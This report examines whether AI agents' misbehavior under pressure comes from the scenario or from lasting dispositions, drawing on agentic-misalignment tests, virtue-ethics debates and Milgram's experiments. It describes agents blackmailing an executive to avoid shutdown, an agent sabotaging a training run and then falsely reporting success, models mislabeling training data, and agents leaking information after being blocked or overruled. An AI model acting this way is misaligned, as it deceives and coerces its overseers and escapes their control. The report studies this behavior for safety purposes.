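# Situational Pressure and Standing Disposition as Explanations of AI Agent Misbehavior

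## The behavior and the two explanations of it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, with little supervision, using tools such as an email account or a code editor. In tests, some agents have blackmailed, deceived or sabotaged the people they worked for when those people were about to replace them or stood in the way of their goal. The same agents rarely or never do this without such pressure. One explanation is that the situation causes the behavior. Another is that the pressure brings out a tendency the model has in every situation. How well test results predict an agent's behavior in a real company depends on which explanation is right.

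### Agents, prompts and training

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt as a task unfolds and interact with its surroundings, for instance by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. A chatbot can write a threatening letter, but an agent with an email account can also send it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that when an agent fails, people have less chance to step in before the failure does harm.

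Whoever deploys an agent usually writes it a system prompt, which comes before any user message and sets the model's role and general behavior. Developers intend the system prompt to take priority over the user's instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content. If a user then asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. In the tests discussed here, the system prompt typically gives the agent its goal, and the problem appears later, in the emails and files the agent reads.

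The model is trained in two phases. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of books, news, code and forum posts. To predict a story well, it needs some grasp of what the characters want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a pretrained model completing a story about a man whose ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. He writes her a lukewarm reference. By the end of pretraining, a model can continue the speech and behavior of many such characters, including AIs from science fiction.

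Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. In the account favored by Marks and colleagues, this phase refines one of the many characters the model can already play. Post-training need not cover every kind of work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models in 2025, most of the safety training was ordinary chat without tool use.

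### The 2025 blackmail study

The best-known evidence comes from a staged scenario, an invented situation in which researchers give an agent the chance to misbehave. Anthropic published the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025, and Chin (2026) summarizes the set-up in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. The agent learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways of reaching the goal. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown.

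Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* later reported that Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's most capable models, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta at 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 79%. These rates come from a scenario built so that blackmail was the only way left to influence the outcome.

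The scenario combined two situational pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the agent's assigned goal and what the people in charge now wanted. Kutasov and colleagues print some of the reasoning that models produced in a version where the assigned goal was to serve American interests. The firm's new leaders had other priorities, its chief executive had approved the wipe, and a colleague had already tried and failed to talk the executive, Kyle, out of it. A typical blackmailing model reasoned that its decommissioning would end its ability to serve the goal, and that using the affair was the most effective way to prevent this. It also noted that using personal information this way "could be considered blackmail", and went ahead. Nothing in the goal called for harm to anyone. The reasoning moved from a harmless goal to a harmful act because of the threat of replacement,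 so proponents of either explanation can cite the transcript as evidence.

### Where things stand

The original result no longer holds for Anthropic's newer models. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, had a perfect score on the test and never resorted to blackmail. The company credits changes in its training, citing experiments that, like others, retrain models and test them under the same pressure. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the result covers only the present set of tests, and that they cannot rule out other scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

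Two months later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave further reason for the caution in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They looked for new failures in frontier models from six developers and found four kinds. The most striking occurred in a fictional AI laboratory, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project to remove certain internal representations from a model during training. The scenario's records showed that the agent had objected to the latest run and that the project lead had responded by restricting its right to post in the discussion channel. The run was queued for that night. The agent planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it, so the run completed normally but removed nothing. The next morning, the agent reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the lead asked directly whether the run had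 used the approved file.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid the interference in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 covertly interfered once. The ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. In other scenarios, a Claude model coached a hesitant employee to pass on confidential findings after the firm's systems had blocked the model's own emails to outsiders, and several Claude models grading transcripts gave false labels when the true label would have helped to train refusals out of later models. The fourth kind of failure, helping with a user's fraud, raises a different issue, discussed below.

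Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models, so a model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail. Twenty runs can show little more than that a behavior recurs. Still, the pressure in the laboratory scenario came from a disagreement and a closed channel for complaint, with no threat to shut the agent down, so blackmail over a shutdown is one case of a wider behavior.

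### The two explanations

On the situational explanation, the scenario itself produces the harmful behavior. It gives a competent system a goal, a deadline, a damaging secret and an email account, and removes the milder options, so the harmful act is the only remaining move that serves the goal. Chin traces the argument to Steve Omohundro's 2008 work, which held that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so even a chess program has a reason to avoid being switched off. The behavior then follows from the combination of goal, environment and available actions, without any inner will to survive, and changing the environment changes the incentive. Researchers' experience in building such tests fits this explanation. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the first versions of its scenarios typically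 produced no misconduct and had to be reworked until some appeared. It also raises a stronger suspicion, that perhaps a sufficiently crafted environment can push a model into any behavior and self-preservation is not special. Milder changes in context also affect what models choose. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million either-or choices from five models, placing the same questions inside different writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The rates at which the models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The paper concludes that such preferences are measurements of a model in a context and should not be treated as fixed properties of the model. Situationism, a long tradition in psychology that often appeals to Stanley Milgram's obedience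 experiments, makes much the same claim about people. If the claim also holds for AI agents, the 96% figure describes one scenario and is a poor guide to what Claude Opus 4 would do in any other.

The dispositional explanation holds that training leaves a model with standing dispositions, tendencies that it carries from one situation to the next but that most tasks do not bring out. Marks and colleagues regard the traits of the Assistant character as a key determinant of what an AI assistant does. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests went on to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to code. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on a character produces changes that are coherent, persistent and transferable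 across contexts, and argues that misalignment of this sort is best understood as the acquisition and activation of dispositions. Developers work on a similar assumption. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic intends for Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want values that keep the model safe "across all circumstances", and observe that training even a quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Results from the blackmail test also support this explanation. If one Claude model blackmails in 96% of runs and a later one never does on the same test, the test cannot account for the difference. On this explanation, the 96% rate was a symptom of a disposition, and the concern is where else that disposition will surface, perhaps in a form that looks nothing like blackmail.

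The evidence does not divide cleanly between the two explanations. Trhlik and colleagues found that the models' broad ordering of outcomes across categories stayed the same when the task changed, so a disposition could consist in that stable ordering. Chin argues that the incentives explain the behavior, but also takes the differences between companies' models as a sign that specific training choices matter. Chin also expects that a model that no longer blackmails will defend its goal in some other way. Under both explanations, a blackmail email depends on the model and the situation, but they differ on what an observer can infer about situations that nobody has tested.

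In an invented case, a model blackmails in 30 of 100 runs of a scenario like the one from 2025, and a hospital is considering it as a purchasing agent. Nobody at the hospital plans to replace the model, and it has no access to anyone's secrets, but the head of the department has just overruled its choice of supplier. If the threat, the secret and the lack of alternatives produced the 30%, the hospital can expect a rate close to zero, because all three are absent there. If the 30% came from a readiness to get around people who block the goal, being overruled could trigger that readiness too. The agent might then withhold a cancellation or leave one bid out of a price comparison, rather than blackmail anyone. The test result is the same under both explanations, so a safety officer who has only that number cannot choose between the forecasts.

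Low rates of misbehavior are no easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues imagine a model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown. It may have little tendency toward self-preservation, or it may just tend not to interfere with any procedure that people have set up. The two possibilities predict different behavior when the threat to the model does not look like a shutdown procedure. The researchers therefore prefer to measure how behavior changes as one feature of the situation changes, rather than rely on a single rate.

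### What counts as the behavior

Järviniemi and colleagues use the term "unsanctioned behavior" for actions a model takes on its own initiative that violate norms or human intentions. They avoid the more common "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values differ from ours, which is only one possible explanation. The neutral term suits this report for the same reason. It also covers conduct much milder than blackmail. In one of their scenarios, an agent selects important messages for a chief executive, and the misconduct is suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the agent.

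This report covers unsanctioned behavior by AI agents under pressure, when no attacker is involved and no one has instructed the agent to do harm. An emphatic goal in the system prompt counts as part of the pressure if the goal itself is harmless. A web page with a planted command to email someone's conversation history to a stranger is an attack, and obeying it is a different defect that is not covered here. Deliberate misuse by criminals is also excluded, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats malicious use separately from malfunctions.

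Obeying a harmful request is closer to the subject of this report but still falls outside it. Lynch and colleagues call this harmful compliance and distinguish it from agentic misalignment, in which a model acts against its instructions to pursue a motivation of its own. Both occurred in their fraud scenario, in which a founder winding up his company asks an agent on his laptop to tidy a spreadsheet and points to a line recording a $35,000 transfer to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 deleted the line as asked, which is harmful compliance. In another, the same model passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer handling the closure and, after the founder told it to stop, warned the investors. This second case falls within the subject, though many readers will sympathize with the agent, because it overrode the person in charge on its own initiative and irreversibly.

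Both explanations concern a model's propensity to blackmail or sabotage, meaning how likely it is to do so in a given situation, rather than its capability, meaning whether it is able to. Some well-known tests measured only capability. Chin notes that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, described its 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 as a test of capability. A result of that kind shows that the model can recognize deception as a way to reach its goal, but not how readily it would deceive in ordinary work.

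## What a standing disposition is and how one is inferred

A propensity concerns one situation at a time, while a disposition covers many, including some that never occur. Calling a wine glass fragile means that it would probably break if something struck it, and it is fragile even if nothing ever does. A steel cup would survive the same blow, so fragility is a property of the glass, although it shows only when something strikes it.

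For this reason, the fact that an agent misbehaves only under pressure does not by itself count against a disposition, since a fragile glass also breaks only under pressure. An agent that blackmails only when someone threatens to replace it may have a conditional disposition to blackmail under threat, which it retains during routine work such as sorting invoices. The absence of blackmail during that work rules out only a tendency to blackmail in all circumstances, which hardly anyone has proposed.

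In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Lack of Character*, the philosopher John Doris says that a person with a trait will show the matching behavior, in circumstances that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. He admits that this is imprecise and lets the threshold vary. Loyalty may require unfailing performance, compassion may require taking only some of the opportunities to help, and faltering now and then may be enough to make someone a coward. The threshold for a worrying trait in an AI agent is probably low as well. Few hospitals would keep a purchasing agent that sabotaged one in fifty of the decisions that went against it, even though it would be reliable in the ordinary sense.

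One disposition can also hide another, which philosophers call masking. Doris's example is a friendly person who never acts friendly because of crippling shyness. Similarly, a model's wish to keep running would be masked if it never showed because the model respected shutdown procedures. Doris puts the burden of proof on whoever attributes friendliness to someone who repeatedly fails to act friendly. The same rule seems fair for agents. Anyone who suspects a masked disposition should say what would unmask it, since otherwise no observation could count against the suspicion.

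A language model can have a standing disposition without having a character in the full human sense. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that such character needs a body whose regulation gives the agent something at stake, continuity over time, and a model of itself tied to lasting values. A disposition such as the fragility of a glass needs none of these. Zare also argues that approved outputs are not enough to establish that a model is aligned, and that developers need evidence that its dispositions stay stable when conditions and incentives change. That evidence is needed even for dispositions that don't amount to character.

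### Three claims about a model that blackmails

Someone who reads that a model blackmailed an executive to prevent its own shutdown may conclude that the model values its own survival. That would be a broad trait, so it should show in situations that have little in common except a threat to the model's survival. For example, the model might copy itself to another server, hide its mistakes from an audit that could lead to its withdrawal, or argue against its replacement when a user asks for neutral advice.

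A more modest conclusion is that the model coerces people when it has a deadline, a damaging secret to use and no other route to its goal. This narrow, conditional disposition is still a standing fact about the model, produced by training, but it supports few predictions about other kinds of situations.

The model may also have no specific disposition toward coercion or survival, because a carefully built prompt could get almost any act out of it. The prompt must still act on some disposition, but that may be only a readiness to continue a story in the direction it is already heading. With a different prompt, the same model would have written a gracious resignation letter. On this view, coercion should appear in real use only where circumstances happen to form a similar story.

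The narrow claim does not justify the broader one, made by some commentators, that the AI "will blackmail to survive." A disposition can also exist even when its trigger is hard to find, so the researchers' effort in constructing the scenario does not show that the AI has no such disposition, as critics who say they set the whole thing up assume. The effort does suggest that the trigger is rare, which matters a good deal for how often anyone will encounter it.

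Equally broad traits can also lead to different predictions. In the previous section's invented example, a hospital overruled its purchasing agent but didn't threaten to replace it. A model that values survival would have no special reason to misbehave there, while one broadly ready to get around people who block its goal would. Saying that a model is misaligned, even if true, is therefore too vague to predict how it will behave.

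### The case against broad traits, and the replies

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about people. Gilbert Harman and Doris, its main instigators, challenged the Aristotelian idea of virtue as a firm state of character. They attacked what Doris calls global traits. A person with such a trait shows it reliably when the same kind of situation recurs (stability), and also across situations that vary widely in how easy they make the behavior (consistency). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives the example of a temperate person, who eats moderately in restaurants week after week and is also moderate at home, at airports and with drink.

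In the encyclopedia's account of the argument, if most people had the traditional virtues and vices as global traits, systematic observation would show most people behaving accordingly across varied situations. It does not, so most people lack such traits. The evidence comes from experiments like Milgram's and from studies of helping, in which small changes of circumstance altered what most participants did. The argument relies on people seeming to respond to irrelevant circumstances, not just on their behaving badly. A compassionate person's help, for example, should not depend on having just found a coin. Harman and Doris did not claim that virtue is impossible, and Doris allowed that a few people may have it.

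Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, proposed replacing broad traits with "local" ones, which are stable over time but specific to particular situations. They may be extremely fine-grained. Someone might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a dime in a phone booth, but not when the coin slot is empty. A full list of a person's local traits would support good predictions, but it would not justify calling them "compassionate" or "honest". Doris also expects the same person to have both good and bad local traits. An agent with such traits could blackmail in one sort of email scenario and be scrupulous everywhere else. The insecure-code experiments fit this account poorly, because models that acquired one bad habit in them also acquired others.

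Harman's position softened over the years. In 1999 he wrote that there may be "no such thing as character". In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), he says instead that social psychology undermines our confidence that character traits obviously exist, but does not show that they don't. He also recommended putting less effort into building character and more into arranging institutions so that people do not end up in situations where they will act badly. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to limit what they can access and give them a legitimate way to object, without counting on their trained values to hold.

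Critics answered that the experiments had tested the wrong thing. In *Errors about errors*, Sreenivasan (2002) accepts the data for the sake of argument but finds three faults in how situationists use them. First, they ignore how the subject construes the situation. Second, they count behavior that is only marginally relevant to the trait, as picking up papers arguably is to compassion. Third, they disregard the normative side of virtue. Virtue means responding as one should, so failing to help is not a failure of character when nothing called for help. Of the three, the point about construal applies most directly to language models, because an agent that takes a scenario to be fiction has not faced the choice the researchers meant to give it.

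Rachana Kamtekar argued, in a 2004 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, that traditional virtue ethics has a much richer notion of character than the one its critics attack. In that tradition, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation in judgment, feeling and action, and it requires practical wisdom. A person's consistency therefore has to be judged against their own values, goals and plans, which can make sense of conduct that looks erratic to an observer. Harman was unmoved. He was interested in whether the findings cast doubt on ordinary beliefs about character, or on the conception of character in some version of virtue ethics, and he thought they did.

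Kamtekar's point makes it harder to conclude that an agent's traits are narrow. A model might threaten an executive in one test, coach an employee to leak documents in another and mislabel training data in a third. These acts seem to reflect three unrelated local traits, but they might all serve a single aim. But an ingenious interpreter can find a single aim behind any set of acts, so attributing one to the model is justified only if that aim correctly predicts what the model does in a fourth test.

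Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book started the debate in psychology, later took a position between the two sides. He and his colleagues described personality as a stable pattern of if-then relations between situations and behavior. At a summer camp, they recorded how children behaved when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them and when an adult warned them. One child would become verbally aggressive when teased and another would not. A child's behavior could change from one situation to the next while the pattern stayed the same.

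Mischel also distinguished a situation's outward features, such as the place and the activity, from the features that matter to the person in it. A man may respond defensively to criticism both at the bowling alley and at the office, though an observer would see these as quite different situations. In the blackmail scenario, the shutdown date and the email account are outward features. The model might be reacting to the shutdown itself, which would make the disposition narrow, or to the fact that somebody is about to block its goal, which would make it fairly broad. The blackmail result fits both explanations. As the encyclopedia notes, Mischel's model does not settle whether people's traits are broad or narrow.

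### Level, situation and the combination of the two

A formula from personality research helps to keep these possibilities apart. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, a paper about simulated populations, write a person's behavior as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. Applied to agents, Y could be the percentage of runs in which a model misbehaves. If s(X) is the same for everyone, a threat of replacement must raise every model's rate by the same amount. This is plainly too simple, as a hammer does not affect a glass and a steel cup equally. Harry and Feng therefore add a term for the identity that a context calls up in a particular person, such as parent or employee. The term allows for an interaction, a response to the situation that differs from the response everybody shares. For agents the formula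 becomes

Y = τ + s(X) + i + ε

with i standing for how this model responds to this situation, over and above its usual level and the usual effect of the situation.

The table gives invented rates of misbehavior for three models in three situations. For the moment, the figures contain no noise.

| | Routine task | Agent overruled | Threat of replacement | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 50% | 20% |
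| Model B | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Model C | 0% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Situation's average | 5% | 20% | 35% | 20% |

The right-hand column gives each model's stable level, τ. The bottom row gives each situation's effect as a difference from the overall average of 20%. The routine task lowers the rate by 15 points, being overruled leaves it unchanged, and the threat of replacement raises it by 15. These two terms fully account for Model B's rates, since adjusting its level of 25% for each situation gives the 10%, 25% and 40% in its row. Model B misbehaves 5 points more than the average model in every situation, as a model with a slightly stronger broad trait would.

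For Model A, by contrast, the level of 20% plus 15 points for the threat gives an expected rate of 35%, but the actual rate is 50%, so i is +15. When Model A is overruled, the expected rate is 20% and the actual rate is only 5%, so i is −15. Model A therefore has a narrow conditional disposition. It reacts strongly to the threat of replacement and not at all to being overruled. Model C has the opposite profile, with an i of +15 when overruled and −15 under threat. A safety team that ran only the replacement test would call Model C the safest of the three and Model A the most dangerous, but at the hospital Model C would misbehave six times as often as Model A.

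The same table shows why the claim that "the situation matters more" can mislead even when it is true. The situations' averages account for 56% of the variance in the nine rates, the models' levels for 6% and the interactions for 38%. A situationist could correctly report that situations explain nine times as much as the models' general levels, but this comparison leaves out the interactions, which reflect how particular models react to particular situations. Those reactions are also dispositions of the models. The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to include. Without the replacement column, the models' levels account for 24% of the variance instead of 6%.

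Harry and Feng report that, in personality research, most of the variation in trait-related behavior lies within persons rather than between them. In one study they cite, of Reddit users, the within-person share was 72 to 74%. Within-person variation includes the effects situations have on everyone, interactions between person and situation, and, in that study, measurement noise. A woman who snaps at her brother every Christmas and at nobody else adds to this variation, even though her behavior follows a stable pattern.

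Real measurements contain noise. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of having no incidents in 20 runs, so a difference like that between Model A's 5% and Model C's 0% on the routine task could easily be due to chance. Separating the interaction from the noise term ε requires repeated runs of the same model in the same situation.

Whether two models appear to respond differently to pressure also depends on the scale used. If pressure raises one model's misbehavior rate from 1% to 2% and another's from 33% to 50%, the increases are 1 and 17 percentage points, which looks like a large interaction between model and pressure. But the odds roughly double in both cases, so on that scale the two models respond alike. Percentage points suit forecasts of how many incidents to expect, while odds are better for comparing how susceptible two models are, because a model with a rate near zero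 has little room to move in points.

### Kelley's three tests

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley described three things people consider when deciding whether an act comes from the person or from the circumstances. Consensus is whether other people act the same way in that situation. Distinctiveness is whether the person acts this way only there. Consistency is whether the person does it again when the situation recurs. For agents, a researcher checks consensus by reading down a column of the table above, distinctiveness by reading along a row, and consistency by repeating the runs behind a single cell.

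When consensus, distinctiveness and consistency are all high, the act points to the situation. Suppose a student laughs at a comedian. If the rest of the audience laughs too, and the student seldom laughs at other comedians but laughs at this one again the next night, the comedian is probably funny. When consistency is high but consensus and distinctiveness are low, the act points to the person, as when the student laughs at every comedian and few others do. When only this student laughs, only at this comedian, and does so every night, the explanation is the combination of student and comedian, which is the term i. Low consistency suggests a passing circumstance or chance.

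If most models blackmail in one scenario but not in others, this suggests that the situation explains the behavior. The 2025 results seem to fit this pattern at first sight, since models from several companies blackmailed at high rates. In the 2026 laboratory scenario, consensus was low because nearly all the hidden interference came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that something about Gemini explains the behavior. Doris would probably agree, since *Character and Consistency* treats behavior outside the population norm as better evidence of a trait. But a scenario adjusted against a different model might have produced interference mainly from that model instead.

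Under the consensus test, agreement among subjects counts as evidence that the situation caused their behavior, but the subjects may instead share a disposition. *Character and Consistency* concedes that every individual in a population could in principle have the same trait. This weakness is worse for models than for people because developers pretrain models on overlapping text, including stories about machines that resist being switched off, and use similar methods in post-training. Agreement among sixteen models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among sixteen independent subjects, and it may reflect a disposition the models all acquired from the same sources.

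The same problem affects Harman's argument about people, part of which amounts to the consensus test. Harman reasoned that if people had distinctive characters, they would behave differently from one another in the experiments, but most behaved alike. Webber (2006), in *Character, Common-Sense, and Expertise*, points out that social psychologists call an explanation "dispositional" when it appeals to an uncommon trait and "situational" when it appeals to a common one. "She ran away because there was a lion" is a complete explanation because nearly everyone fears lions. "He ran away because there were buttercups" is incomplete unless the listener knows that he fears buttercups. Both people ran because of a fear they already had. Likewise, explaining Milgram's results by a widespread tendency to obey counts as situational in the psychologists' sense, though that tendency is a disposition.

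The special sense does little harm to an employer choosing between human applicants, since a trait that all of them share cannot help the employer choose. But it can mislead a company deciding whether to deploy any agent at all. If every available model tends to get around people who block its goal, consensus in the blackmail scenario will be high, and anyone applying the tests will attribute the behavior to the situation, even though the company will have the problem whichever model it buys.

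Distinctiveness bears more directly on how broad a disposition is, but how much it reveals depends on which situations are compared. If an agent blackmails under threat but behaves well while summarizing reports, the comparison shows only that the blackmail needs some trigger. Evidence that the trigger is narrow would come from the same agent also accepting being overruled, losing access to its files and having its request flatly refused. Researchers can get around the shared-history problem in the consensus test by deliberately changing a model's training in experiments, which gives them models with a different history to compare.

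### Inferring character from a constrained act

Psychologists have long warned against the opposite mistake, which is attributing behavior to character when circumstances explain it. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. Even when told that an instructor had assigned the position, the students tended to think the writer believed it. In 1977 Lee Ross coined the term "fundamental attribution error" for the general tendency to underrate situations and overrate dispositions as causes of behavior. Someone who reads a transcript of a model committing blackmail and concludes that it has a standing disposition to scheme may be making this error.

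The fundamental attribution error is central to Harman's case. Harman suggests that we think it obvious that people have characters because we regularly attribute acts to character and overlook subtle features of the situation. In Webber's account of the argument, a second bias keeps people from noticing the error, because when they check a judgment of character, they look for acts that fit it and ignore the rest. But Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, sees good reasons to doubt that the effects found in experiments pervade everyday judgments of people, and argues that the error isn't needed to explain the experiments.

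*Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) questions whether the readers of the Castro essays made a mistake at all. The charge of error assumes that the situation fully determined the act, in the way that a power cut makes every light bulb go dark, whether or not it is broken. But students can refuse an instruction. When another researcher asked students to write in favor of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied. Those who comply are therefore somewhat more likely to agree with what they wrote, and a reader who infers this is reasoning correctly.

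In their model, disposition and situation add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an act. Their example is a museum with a donation jar. A visitor with a disposition of 1 gives money 73% of the time when nobody is watching. A stern attendant beside the jar adds 1.5, and the same visitor then gives 92% of the time. A visitor with a disposition of −1 gives 27% of the time when nobody is watching and, by the same formula, 62% with the attendant there. Since the ungenerous visitor still gives less often, a donation in front of the attendant is some evidence of generosity, though weaker than a donation in an empty room.

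Walker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who knew someone's disposition overestimated the situation's influence. Their model explains this as the same inference made in the other direction, whereas a built-in bias toward character cannot explain it.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what this means for an agent. Say an analyst gives a 20% chance that a model has a general readiness to coerce people who block its goal. The analyst thinks that a model with this readiness would blackmail in 90% of runs of a certain scenario, and that a model without it would still do so in 60%, because the scenario leaves so few alternatives. The model blackmails once. The probability that it has the readiness is now

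(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

The blackmail raises the estimate from 20% to 27%, so treating it as proof would be a bigger mistake than ignoring it. If the model had held back, the estimate would have dropped to about 6%, so restraint is more informative than blackmail in a scenario this constraining.

The estimate depends heavily on the 60% figure, the chance that a model without the readiness would blackmail. If such a model would blackmail as often as one with the readiness, the estimate stays at 20%, which is the result that critics of the Castro readers had in mind. If the analyst underestimates the pressure in the scenario and puts the figure at 5%, a single act of blackmail raises the estimate to 82%. An observer can therefore follow Bayes' rule and still overrate character by underestimating the pressure of the situation. This limits what the defense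 by Walker and colleagues can establish, because people do make this mistake. The people Milgram asked to predict his results expected almost nobody to obey to the end.

Running the same scenario more times does not remove the difficulty. A hundred runs would settle the question if the analyst knew that models with the readiness to blackmail do so 90% of the time and models without it 60% of the time. In practice nobody knows those rates, and either kind of model could produce a rate of 96%. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out how models without the readiness behave under the same pressure, or change the pressure and see whether the behavior persists.

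## What Milgram's experiments and the debate over character showed about people

In 1961 and 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order members of the public to give a stranger electric shocks. He ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, changing the pressure on people to see whether their behavior persisted. The results became the best-known evidence for situationism, and Harman and Doris used them to argue against broad character traits.

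### The 1963 experiment

In the first version he published, *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they believed was a study of memory. They included postal clerks, teachers, engineers and laborers. Each received $4.50 to keep whatever happened. In the laboratory, each man met what seemed to be another volunteer, a likable accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always became the teacher. The experimenter strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage.

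The participant sat at a panel of 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and, at the end, "XXX". He received one real shock of 45 volts as a sample. He then tested the learner on a list of word pairs and gave a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. The learner followed a script in which he got about three answers wrong for each one he got right. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

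If a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order. The first was "Please continue" and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the man still refused, the session ended and he faced no penalty.

Milgram described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how 100 Americans would behave. On average, the students expected 1.2% to go to 450 volts, and the most pessimistic said 3%. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram recalled that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to go that far.

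Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) continued to the highest shock. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 who refused, nine stopped at 300 or 315 volts, the two points where the learner pounded on the wall, and the other five stopped by 375. The refusals therefore followed the learner's protest more closely than the labels on the panel.

Many of the men who obeyed were visibly distressed, sweating, trembling and stuttering. Some told the experimenter that what they were doing was senseless but kept doing it. Milgram attributed their obedience partly to many features of the situation, including Yale's reputation, the apparently worthy purpose, the learner's initial consent and the lack of time to think. But he also traced the conflict to "two deeply ingrained behavior dispositions", one against harming people and one toward obeying legitimate authority. His explanation of the most famous result in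 situationism therefore relied on dispositions, though he thought nearly everyone shared them.

### How obedience rose and fell

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) collected the results of 23 versions of the experiment from Milgram's publications and archived notes. They excluded two in which continuing to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Across the other 21 versions, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) continued to 450 volts. The table gives a selection.

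| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 | 73% |
| Learner next door, pounds on the wall (1963) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner next door, cries out | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
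| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 3% |

In the last row, participants had the same victim and the same switches but could choose the shock level themselves, and only one of 40 chose the highest. This makes it hard to argue that the other conditions merely let people be as cruel as they already wanted to be.

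Haslam and colleagues coded the versions of Milgram's experiment for 14 features and estimated the effect of each while holding the others constant. Eight had a reliable effect. Letting participants choose the shock level cut the odds of reaching 450 volts by a factor of about 16, and rebellious peers cut them by a factor of about 12. Having someone else press the switch multiplied the odds by about 9.

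The prestige of the setting had no reliable effect on obedience. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants obeyed, which textbooks usually contrast with the 25 of 40 who obeyed in the version where the learner cries out. But Milgram also ran one script twice at Yale with different actors, and 26 of 40 obeyed the first time and 20 of 40 the second, so a gap of six people can evidently appear without any change in the design.

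### The hurried seminarians

A decade later Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied a much milder pressure, being late. Students at Princeton Theological Seminary first completed questionnaires on whether religion was for them a means to other ends, an end in itself or a search for meaning. Each then came in alone to prepare a short talk, either on careers for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest walks past an injured man and an outsider stops to help him.

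An assistant sent each student to another building to record the talk. He told some that they were already late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

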